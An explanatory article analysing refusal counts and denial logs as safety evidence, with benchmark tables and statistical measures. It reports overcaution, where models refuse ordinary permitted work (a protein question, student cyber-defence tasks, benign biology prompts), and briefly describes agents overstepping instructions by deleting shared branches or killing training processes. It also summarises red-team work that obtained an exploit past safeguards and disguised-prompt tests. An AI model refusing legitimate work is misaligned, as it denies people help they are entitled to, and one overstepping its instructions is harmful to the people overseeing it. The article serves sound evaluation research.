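# Refusal rates and denial logs as evidence of AI safety

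## What a refusal count is and why it is taken as evidence of safety

A refusal count is the number of times an AI system declined to do what someone asked. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. They also add separate checks that can block a request before it reaches the model, an answer before it reaches the user, or an action the model tries to take on a computer. These systems usually log refusals and blocks, and developers, outside evaluators and buyers often cite the total as evidence that a system is safe.

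People are sometimes right to treat a high refusal count as evidence that an AI system is safe, but the inference rests on several assumptions that nobody can check from the count alone.

### Three kinds of denial

A refusal is a reply, written by the model itself, that declines all or part of a request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives an example from tests on social-media campaigns. The model helped with the legitimate messages but declined to produce the coordinated posting schedule and back-dated account histories that would have passed the accounts off as independent people. Because this kind of refusal is in the text of the reply, testers have a person or a program read the replies and count the refusals. Anthropic's service can also label a response when the model refuses, and software can count those labels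 without reading the text.

A block comes from a filter outside the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026 a journalist typed "What is protein?" into Claude Fable 5, and the question triggered a safety filter, which passed the conversation to a weaker model. These filters are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains to software developers that a classifier can intervene before the model has written anything or partway through an answer. The developer's program then receives a successful response with the word "refusal" in the field that gives the reason the output stopped, often along with a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio".

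Rejected actions come from AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (disused parallel versions of a software project). The agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as an example of a command that the permission system in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, should block.

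That system decides in three steps. It first allows harmless tools on a fixed list, such as those for reading and searching files, and anything the user has chosen to permit, unless the permission is very broad. It then allows edits inside the project folder, because people can review them in the project's version history. Everything else goes to a classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and, if it flags the action, reasons through the case a second time. If the classifier rejects an action, the agent receives the reason and may try another approach. After three rejections in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to a human.

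A denial is any refusal, block or rejected action, and a denial log stores one entry for each recorded denial.

### A test score and a live count

People use denial numbers in two quite different ways. One is a score on a fixed set of prompts that the testers chose because they were harmful:

refusal rate = refusals ÷ harmful prompts in the test set

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is one such set, with 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories. The categories come from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. Across 22 models, refusal rates ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

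The other use is a count of denials among real users. It may be a raw total, or a share:

live denial rate = sessions with at least one denial ÷ all sessions in the period

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of live sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, had included a classifier denial since mid-May. Anthropic called this "evidence it's doing real work". Some publishers divide by requests or actions instead of sessions, which gives a different figure for the same events.

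Someone decides the right answers for a test set in advance, but nobody has done so for live traffic, where the refusal count also changes with what people ask for that month. The auto mode announcement includes a proper test, in which a research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Every command in that experiment was dangerous by design, so 89% is a catch rate. But Gusto's 10% could come from a classifier that catches nearly everything dangerous, or from one that mostly interrupts ordinary work.

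A fall in live counts can also be presented as good news. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and described the safeguards as equally robust. The company has therefore presented the presence of denials as good news for one product and a drop in denials as good news for another. Both readings may well be correct, but confirming them requires information about which requests the filters stopped, which the count does not provide.

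### Why the number is popular

Refusal counts are taken as evidence of safety partly because they are easy to collect. Running AIR-Bench on 22 models produces about 125,000 replies, and Zeng and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, label them. Its labels agreed strongly with human ones (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). A live count of blocks takes even less work, since the service already marks each one. Other tests take more work. The experiment with dangerous commands needed more than a thousand paid people, and one outside firm spent roughly 74 hours trying to break Fable 5.1's safeguards.

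A refusal rate is also a single percentage, which fits in a table and lets buyers rank products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit's expert panel grades nine AI companies, includes Stanford University's AIR-Bench leaderboard among its indicators. A newer public ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first.

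Developers publish similar scores themselves. The Fable 5.1 system card uses the "harmless response rate" as its headline measure, which is the share of harmful prompts to which the model's reply did not assist the harm. This is slightly broader than a refusal rate because it also counts replies that redirect the user to something safe. The model scored 94.67% on its own and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions.

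The plainest version of the metric is in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and its catalogue collects ways of assessing AI systems. The entry for "Reject Rate" has this formula:

reject rate = rejected queries ÷ total queries

The total here is all the inputs in the evaluation, harmful or not. The entry recommends the rate for safety checks, for testing how a model copes with hostile or ambiguous inputs, and for tuning refusal behaviour, and lists "easy to compute" among its merits. It also mixes cases where a model declines an unsafe request with cases where a system is uncertain, holds back and passes the case to a human. Both are worth measuring, but a high rate means something different in each.

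The entry does include sound warnings that users should break the reject rate down by type of input and pair it with other measures, including the rate of harm. The OECD also states on the page that it neither vets nor endorses the metrics it lists, so a vendor who calls the reject rate "an OECD metric" is claiming more than the catalogue supports.

### From "many denials" to "safe"

Anyone who argues from a high denial figure to a safe system needs five things to be true.

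1. The denied requests were harmful. The protein question was not. Anthropic warns developers that benign work can set off its cybersecurity and biology filters, and in August 2026 it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported. Some denials involve no judgement about harm at all. In recent versions of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, an unattended run with no permission mode set denies any action that needs approval, unless the user has arranged for a rule or script to approve it. A dull configuration choice can fill a log this way.

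2. The harmful requests were denied. A denial log has no entry for the ones that got through. When Anthropic ran its auto mode classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier let 17% of them pass. (With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.) Actions that the fixed list or the project-folder rule waves through never reach the classifier in the first place.

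3. The denial stopped the harm. A user who gets a "no" can rephrase, or go elsewhere. Trajectory Labs, the firm that spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1, found that the safeguards blocked requests which stated the attack openly. In four sessions its testers nonetheless obtained a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. They used material from requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and a weaker second model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, so Fable 5.1 may have contributed little. Still, blocking the open requests did not prevent the exploit.

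4. The log holds every event once, under the right name. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell developers that classifier blocks are distinct from the model's own refusals, and that both nevertheless arrive with the same label, "refusal". The UK AI Security Institute's testing software gives that label yet another name, "content_filter", as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* notes. Counting once is no easier. Bricken and colleagues warn that sending a blocked request again simply gets it blocked again, so one stubborn user or one badly written program can turn a single request into a dozen entries.

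5. The published figure represents normal use. The two harmless response rates for Fable 5.1 differ by under five percentage points, which sounds minor until one looks at the failures: 5.33% against 0.47%, about eleven times as many without the website's instructions. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra real-time checks that surround the model in production, so neither figure describes the complete service that customers use. Hostile tests distort in another way. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the auto mode classifier with invented scenarios, Anthropic put the miss rate at 7% and cautioned that nobody should read this as the miss rate on real traffic.

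How much these failures matter depends on the claim. A few genuine log entries are enough to show that a filter is switched on. Anthropic describes one from its own offices, in which an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. This is decent evidence that the system can prevent serious damage, but it doesn't show how often the system does so.

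### When a low refusal rate is a warning

Inferring that a model is unsafe from a low refusal rate takes far fewer assumptions than inferring that it is safe from a high one. If a model seldom refuses plainly harmful prompts, testers need to know only that the prompts were harmful and that the replies actually helped. They don't have to assume anything about users or about whether a log is complete. DBRX Instruct's 15% refusal rate on AIR-Bench is a bad result on almost any interpretation.

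A low refusal rate is a warning sign if the model gave harmful help whenever it did not refuse and the prompts were clearly harmful, but both conditions need checking. Zeng and colleagues treat the remaining 85% or so of replies as helpful but potentially harmful content, but that figure includes replies given a middle grade for being ambiguous or failing to engage with the prompt. Some prompts are also not clearly harmful. One asks the model to decide a bank customer's loan application from his income, debts and credit score. A regulator might reasonably want a caveat in the answer, but deciding a loan is not the same sort of act as explaining how to attack a computer network. The warning is strongest when the test uses only requests that hardly anyone would defend. Even then, other safeguards may catch what the model lets through, so a poor score for the model alone does not establish how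 safe the whole service is.

A drop in the rate can be useful even when the score remains high. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then described in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and many of the replies it marked down had discouraged drug use. Some of the drop may therefore reflect where the graders drew the line, a possibility that emerged only from the lower score and a reading of the replies behind it.

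## Why the same refusal rate can describe a good filter and a bad one

A denial count includes both correct and mistaken denials. Telling them apart requires knowing whether each request was harmful and whether the system denied it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Denied | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | correct denial | false allow |
| **Harmless request** | false denial | correct allow |

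A denial log records only refused requests, which are the left-hand column of the table, while a test made up entirely of harmful prompts covers only the top row. Quoting either figure as a safety result leaves out half the table.

### The formula behind the count

Two rates describe what a system does with each kind of request:

detection rate = harmful requests denied ÷ all harmful requests

false denial rate = harmless requests denied ÷ all harmless requests

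To get the number of denials, multiply the harmful requests by the detection rate, multiply the harmless requests by the false denial rate, and add the results. Dividing by all requests gives the share that the system denies:

overall denial rate = share harmful × detection rate + share harmless × false denial rate

A published denial rate is the left side of this equation, and the right side has three unknowns: the share of requests that were harmful, the detection rate and the false denial rate. One equation can't determine three unknowns, so very different systems can produce the same rate.

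Testers can remove one unknown by choosing the prompts. AIR-Bench, for example, aims to contain only harmful prompts. If it does, the share harmful is 1, the second half of the formula drops out, and the denial rate equals the detection rate. But the test doesn't measure the false denial rate.

Someone looking at a single log entry might want to know how likely it is that the denied request was really harmful. Precision answers that:

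precision = harmful requests denied ÷ all requests denied

How well the system tells the two kinds of request apart is a separate matter. A common measure of it is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950:

J = detection rate − false denial rate

A perfect system has a J of 1. A system that denies harmful and harmless requests equally often has a J of 0, whether it denies all of them, none of them or a random half. J is negative if the system denies harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

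The harm gap is the same subtraction with a stricter choice of harmless requests. They have to match the harmful ones in topic or appearance, so that a system can't score well just by reacting to the subject. This choice can reverse which of two filters looks better. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on filters outside the model, reports that two text filters had gaps of 87 and 80 percentage points when the comparison was with ordinary harmless requests. When the harmless requests were hard to tell from harmful ones, the first filter's gap was 22 points and the second's was 71.

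### Two systems with 145 denials each

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. System A denies 95 of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones. System B denies 5 harmful requests and 140 harmless ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in the log | 145 | 145 |
| Overall denial rate | 1.45% | 1.45% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 5% |
| False denial rate | 0.51% | 1.41% |
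| Precision | 65.5% | 3.4% |
| Youden's J | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Harmful requests let through | 5 | 95 |

The first two rows, which a developer would usually publish, are identical for both systems. Yet System A stops nearly everything harmful, while System B stops almost nothing harmful and blocks nearly three times as many innocent users. Even a reader who knew that 100 of the requests were harmful couldn't use the total to distinguish the systems, because the 145 denials could include anywhere from none to all of those 100.

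Suppose that harmful requests double to 200 the next month, while the 9,900 harmless ones and both systems stay the same. System A denies 190 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, so its log grows from 145 entries to 240. System B denies 10 harmful requests and 140 harmless ones, so its log grows from 145 to 150. A manager who compared the two months might conclude that System A had become much stricter, when only the requests had changed. The number of harmful requests that got past System A also doubled, from 5 to 10, even as its denials increased.

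Precision also changes with the traffic. System A's precision rises from 65.5% to 79.2% in the second month, while its J stays at 0.94. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish, gives a real example. It cites earlier results in which three classifiers had precision of 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7% on live user traffic, where only a few percent of inputs were harmful. One of the paper's own test sets is 43.7% harmful and another is 100% harmful. Any classifier that flags anything in the second set has perfect precision on it. A buyer can learn very little from precision on a test set like that about how the classifier will handle ordinary customers.

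### Nineteen models on the same biology prompts

Real models differ in much the same way as the invented systems. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design. (An unrelated benchmark from 2025 has the same name.) The prompts come in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats one task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a given target, and changes only the target. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses a target from a dangerous or high-priority germ, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version uses a toxin or a target from an organism under the strictest controls. Dual-use means that the same knowledge could serve peaceful or harmful ends.

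Weidener and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times. They counted blocks by a filter as refusals, so their "refusal rate" is strictly a denial rate, with all 141 prompts in the denominator. This rate ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. They calculated J for each model by subtracting its rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts.

| Model | All prompts denied | Benign denied | Dual-use denied | J |
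|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest denial rate of the 19 models and Grok 4.20 the seventh highest, but Grok ranks first by J and Kimi thirteenth. Kimi denied nearly everything, including more than nine in ten requests about ordinary human proteins, so its high rate gives almost no information about its ability to recognise danger. Llama, at the bottom of the table, has a J of about zero because it denied almost nothing.

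Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of those were benign. All three versions denied every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on those. The overall denial rate rose from 75% to 90.9%, which a developer could present as a safety improvement in a release announcement, but J fell by about two thirds.

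J also has a weakness, because it treats every denial of a dual-use prompt as correct. The prompts kept a legitimate research framing, and a protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of a treatment for it. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote another 15 prompts that openly sought harm and had no defensive or medical purpose. When they used these in place of the dual-use prompts, J rose from 0.13 to 0.92 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and from 0.06 to 0.89 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Both models had answered most of the dual-use prompts, at least in part, but refused nearly all the openly harmful ones. For GPT-5.4 Mini, J fell from 0.38 to 0.06. Grok stayed at the top and Kimi stayed near the bottom, so the finding about those two holds for either set of prompts, but the order of the models between them depends on which set is used. Fifteen prompts is also a small set, even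 with five attempts at each.

The public leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, ranks models by the version of J that uses the openly harmful prompts, so its order differs from the paper's main ranking. Its top three models deny 46%, 7% and 8% of the main set, so it would be hard to guess from those figures that they rank next to each other.

Weidener and colleagues also recorded a reason for each denial. Of 2,223 denials by Anthropic's models, 2,218 (99.8%) were coded "safety policy". The researchers took this as a sign of a few standard refusal templates rather than case-by-case reasoning, and suggested that the result describes Anthropic's whole service and not only the model. They seem right about the service, but the 99.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study automatically gave the "safety policy" code to any reply that came back as filtered, without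 a judge reading it. In a smaller follow-up experiment, the great majority of the Claude denials were filtered replies. The code probably shows that a filter acted, but it shows much less about why.

The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test disguised or hostile prompts, that they used one standing instruction for all models in the main test, and that no expert judged whether each borderline prompt deserved a denial. Without those judgments, the study can't show whether Anthropic's models, which denied about 93% of the borderline prompts, were being careful or excessive.

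### What a test with only harmful prompts misses

RefusalBench used plainly worded requests. Many other safety tests disguise a harmful request to see whether a model still refuses it, but most of these tests don't include harmless requests in the same disguise. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of four small open models 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts on matching themes, first in plain text and then disguised. The figures are refusal rates, where 1 means the model refused every prompt.

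| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, plain | Harmless, disguised | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

On disguised harmful prompts, the highest and lowest refusal rates differ by only 0.08, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.04 among four identical models. On disguised harmless prompts, the gap is 0.69. A benchmark that used only the harmful prompts would rate all four models as very safe and provide almost no basis for ranking them. It would put Llama first, although Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and refused 99% of both.

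Mistral refused only 38% of harmful requests in plain text but 91% of the same requests in disguise. Its refusal rate for harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 63%, so the model was more likely reacting to the odd format than becoming safer.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether safety training helps. The developers of Tülu 3 had released a version of the model from each of three training stages, so the researchers ran the same prompts on all three. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of disguised harmful prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.94, a change of five replies out of 100 that could be chance (p = 0.06). Refusals of disguised harmless prompts fell from 0.79 to 0.48. The harm gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46, an improvement of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38). The training had made the model much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but a test with only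 harmful prompts would have shown either no change or a slight decline.

These results come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and the comparison across all four models uses only one kind of disguise. With another kind, Llama's harm gap was 0.18 instead of zero. For Llama, most of the loss came from the standard wording that the test put around each prompt, before the request itself was disguised. The harmful-only score would still have missed the problem, whatever its cause.

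If a developer has chosen to refuse all disguised text, perhaps on the grounds that hardly any honest user sends it, the test result should be reported as "refuses this format" and not as evidence that the model recognises harm. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether that policy is justified. A harm gap of zero can also mean that a system lets everything through. The two text filters in *0%, 45%, or 99%* blocked none of 300 inputs, harmful or harmless, when the inputs arrived through a channel the filters could not read.

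### When every denial is a mistake

The opposite of a harmful-only test uses only legitimate requests. Every denial is then a mistake, so the denial rate equals the false denial rate.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, analysed a set like this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026). It contained 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. In a sample, human readers counted fewer refusals than the researchers' software did, so the true figure is probably lower.

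The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, 18.9% of those about responding to an attack and none of those about reading logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three models are now old, so the figures are poor guides to current products, but the method would work on any model.

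Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), the lead researcher mostly blamed this vocabulary for the refusals, but the paper itself makes a more cautious claim. Predictions of refusal based on the listed words and any claims of permission scored 0.57, barely better than guessing, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the meaning of the whole prompt scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to attacks, which individual words only partly capture.

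Saying that the work was authorised didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, and 11.6% of those that didn't. Part of that gap could come from the kinds of task in which students mentioned authorisation, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to remove those claims. The refusal rate dropped from 21.8% to 13.7%.

Some of the 291 refusals may have been reasonable given the prompt, even though the requests were legitimate. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, as practice for a competition. The researchers knew that the request came from a sanctioned event, but the model had only the student's word for it, and an attacker could have typed the same thing. Either way, someone reading a monthly report based on the denial log would see 291 cybersecurity requests that the models had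 turned down, and couldn't tell that none of those refusals had stopped an attacker.

### Whether safer models have to refuse more

There is some historical support for treating a high refusal rate as a good sign. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first large test of over-refusal, which is when a model refuses requests it could safely answer. The researchers used a language model to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded risky, and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. The test contains 80,000 of these harmless prompts and 600 harmful ones for comparison.

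Across 32 models in 2024, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A higher refusal rate on harmful prompts therefore usually reflected a greater tendency to refuse in general.

A developer can raise a detection rate by making the system refuse more readily overall, which also raises the false denial rate, or by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The correlation suggests that models at the time differed mostly in how readily they refused. GPT-3.5 Turbo fits this pattern. Between its March 2023 and January 2024 releases, its refusal rate on the harder harmless prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the later release refused only 62% of the harmful ones. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be helpful and safe, the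 model refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and about 55% more of the harmless ones.

The OR-Bench correlation uses a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts, which Cui and colleagues selected because several leading models refused them. Selecting prompts this way exaggerates how often models refuse harmless requests in general. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset but 73% of the full 80,000 prompts.

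*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a later audit of 21 open models, found no such pattern. The correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful help was −0.03, or practically none. Airavata, a small model from India, refused 40.7% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and still gave harmful help on 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% and gave harmful help on 0.16%, so at least on this test a model could rarely refuse harmless prompts and rarely give harmful help.

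The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. The studies tested different models, and Cui and colleagues measured refusals of harmful prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas measured harmful answers. A model can respond to a harmful prompt without refusing or helping, for instance by correcting a false premise. With only 21 models, the audit's correlation of −0.03 is compatible with a moderate link in either direction (roughly −0.46 to 0.41). The audit doesn't prove that caution and safety are unrelated, but given its results, it would be unwise to assume that one brings the other.

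The gap between "did not refuse" and "helped" can be large. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an agent for drug research refused only 8.7% of explicitly harmful requests, but attacks on it succeeded 1.3% of the time. About nine in ten requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. The "allowed" column of the table at the start of this section therefore contains many replies that were useless to an attacker, and a tester who wants to know how much harm got through has to read the replies.

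### Paying for caution when the harm is grave

Some people may accept these points and still prefer the system that refuses more. They argue that if a single missed request could help someone cause an epidemic, frustrating thousands of biology students is a much smaller harm. The argument is sound in principle, so low precision doesn't by itself make a filter bad. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against fraud by impersonation, gives a precision of 47.4% for a defence in an invented service with 100,000 interactions, of which 100 are attacks. The defence stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of innocent interactions through, so it stops 90 attacks and also interrupts about 100 innocent people. If there were only one attack instead of 100, precision would drop below 1%, but the defence might still be justified if the harm were grave enough.

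Whether it is a bargain depends on a comparison. A filter is worth its false denials when

harmful requests × detection rate × harm prevented per denial > harmless requests × false denial rate × cost of a false denial

Suppose that, for the two invented systems, stopping one harmful request is worth as much as avoiding 1,000 false denials. System B prevents 5,000 units of harm and causes 140 through false denials, so it is better than no filter. But it also lets through 95 harmful requests, or 95,000 units of harm. System A lets through only 5,000 units and causes 50 through false denials. The grave-harm argument therefore justifies accepting false denials, but it also makes System B look far worse than before. The higher the stakes, the more the missed requests matter, and a denial log doesn't record them.

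Assuming that each harmful request would do more harm can't make up for the missing information either. With 145 denials and 100 harmful requests, the denials could have prevented anywhere from 0 to 100,000 units of harm. The comparison also assumes that a denial prevents the harm.

A developer who already has a filter can use tests that pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one to see how much risk extra false denials would remove. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a leaderboard on threats to national security and public safety, reports a risk score for harmful answers and an over-refusal score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a risk score of 12.96 and refused 21.07% of the harmless prompts, while OpenAI's o3 has a risk score of 16.01 and refused 7.42%. A cautious buyer might still choose Claude, but it refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts, and its lower risk score may not reflect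 a real difference because the margins of error overlap.

Opus 4.7's extra false denials brought no benefit that RefusalBench could measure, because the model's predecessors already denied every dual-use prompt. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a wider filter might catch disguised requests, which the benchmark did not contain. Supporting that claim would require measuring the detection rate on disguised requests before and after the change, because refusals could have risen by the same amount whether or not the filter caught more of them.

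The harm from a false denial is also harder to measure than the argument about biology students implies. If a model refuses to help a hospital's security team during an attack, the refusal itself reduces safety. Campbell and colleagues argue that such refusals favour attackers, who can switch to models without safeguards, while defenders often have to use the tools their employers approve. They recommend measuring the effect on defenders' work but don't quantify it. The false denial rate also has to be measured among people whose legitimate work resembles what the filter is meant to block. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activity, low false blocking on one benchmark did not mean low false blocking on legitimate requests about the same topics as the harmful ones. A filter could have a tiny false denial rate on everyday questions and still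 block most of the work of vaccine researchers.

The exact share of requests that are harmful is usually unknown. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible rates instead of picking one, and using the most disruptive checks only where a mistake would do serious harm. For example, a bank might phone customers back before a large transfer but not for routine calls. A larger share of the interactions it checked would then be real attacks, and it would inconvenience fewer innocent customers for each attack it stopped.

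## How a reply comes to be labelled a refusal

A judge has to label each reply as a refusal or not before the rates in the previous section can be calculated. The judge may be a list of phrases, a language model, a panel of models or a person. Judges often disagree about the same reply, so changing the judge can greatly change the refusal rate reported for the same model.

### Matching phrases

The cheapest method is a program that searches each reply for a list of phrases, such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", and labels the reply a refusal if it contains one. The program always gives the same reply the same label, but it can mislabel a helpful reply, such as "I can't give legal advice, but you have 30 days to appeal", as a refusal. It also misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases.

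Weidener and colleagues used a list of phrases to identify refusals among replies to the 15 openly harmful prompts in RefusalBench. Their program searched the first 600 characters of each reply and counted empty and filtered replies as refusals. On a sample of 150 replies, its labels matched those of a three-model panel 97.3% of the time. In all four disagreements, the program missed a hedged refusal that the panel identified.

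Results can depend heavily on which phrases are on the list. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) studied whether chatbots treat people differently depending on their apparent race or nationality. Two models were given the openings of Wikipedia sentences and asked for a one-sentence response. Some prompts introduced the user as White, Black or Singaporean, while others had no introduction and used standard English or a dialect. One of the models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, sometimes asked for the rest of the prompt, so the study's list included "please provide" and "provide the full prompt". In a manual check of 504 replies, the list flagged no compliant reply and missed two or three non-compliant ones.

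The list flagged 1,743 of Gemma's roughly 13,200 replies, but only 38 of those explicitly declined. The other 1,705 were evasions, mostly requests like "provide the full prompt". Gemma's refusal rate was 13.2% if evasions count as refusals and 0.3% if they don't. Counting evasions also changes which users seem worst off. Users introduced as White received the most explicit refusals (15), while users introduced as Black received by far the most evasions (630).

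Haq and Saldías count both kinds of reply as refusals because the user doesn't get a completed sentence either way. That is reasonable in a study of unequal service, especially since Gemma completed 706 of the fragments for some profiles but not for others. It would be much less suitable in a safety report, because asking for the rest of an unfinished sentence is not a decision about harm.

### A model as judge

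A language model can read the request and the whole reply, apply a written definition of refusal and return a label, sometimes with a short reason. It handles unusual wording better than a phrase list does, but it can still misread a cautious answer.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) checked this in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, where a proper answer is a number on a scale. They used a phrase list and then a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to flag replies as refusals. Three people independently reviewed 500 of the flagged replies, and at least two of them found a real answer in 136 (27.2%). The reviewers agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.976).

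In some of the misread replies, the model wrote that it had no data and then estimated a number. In others, it declined to give a personal opinion and then offered the number as a hypothetical. In a third group, it answered the question, but as an AI assistant instead of as the resident of the country that the prompt had asked it to play.

The researchers also wrote a program to find such replies. People confirmed 123 of the 138 that it flagged in the sample. When run on all 218,901 supposed refusals, it flagged 79,818, or 36.5%, which is an estimate and not a human count. It had flagged only 27.6% of the sample. A gap that wide would almost never occur by chance, so the 500 sampled replies probably didn't represent the full collection. Still, at least a quarter of the "refusals" were probably answers.

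The judge's mistakes affected some models much more than others. Zahraei and colleagues measured how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. After correction, that difference fell from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic model, and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya Expanse 8B. Both models tend to write long, hedged replies that go off topic. The average over all 26 models fell only from 7.3 points to 6.2, because the figures for the other 24 hardly changed or rose slightly. The errors did not change the study's general conclusion, but they would have badly misled anyone deciding whether to use FANAR.

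A larger judge with a clearer definition can do better. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini and compared its labels on 200 replies with those of two models from other companies. It wrongly called a reply a refusal in 4% to 5% of cases and missed a refusal about as often. These rates measure only disagreement with the other two models, and all three could misread the same reply. Repeating the whole test with the same prompts and settings changed 1% to 4.3% of the verdicts, mostly because the models under test worded their replies slightly differently.

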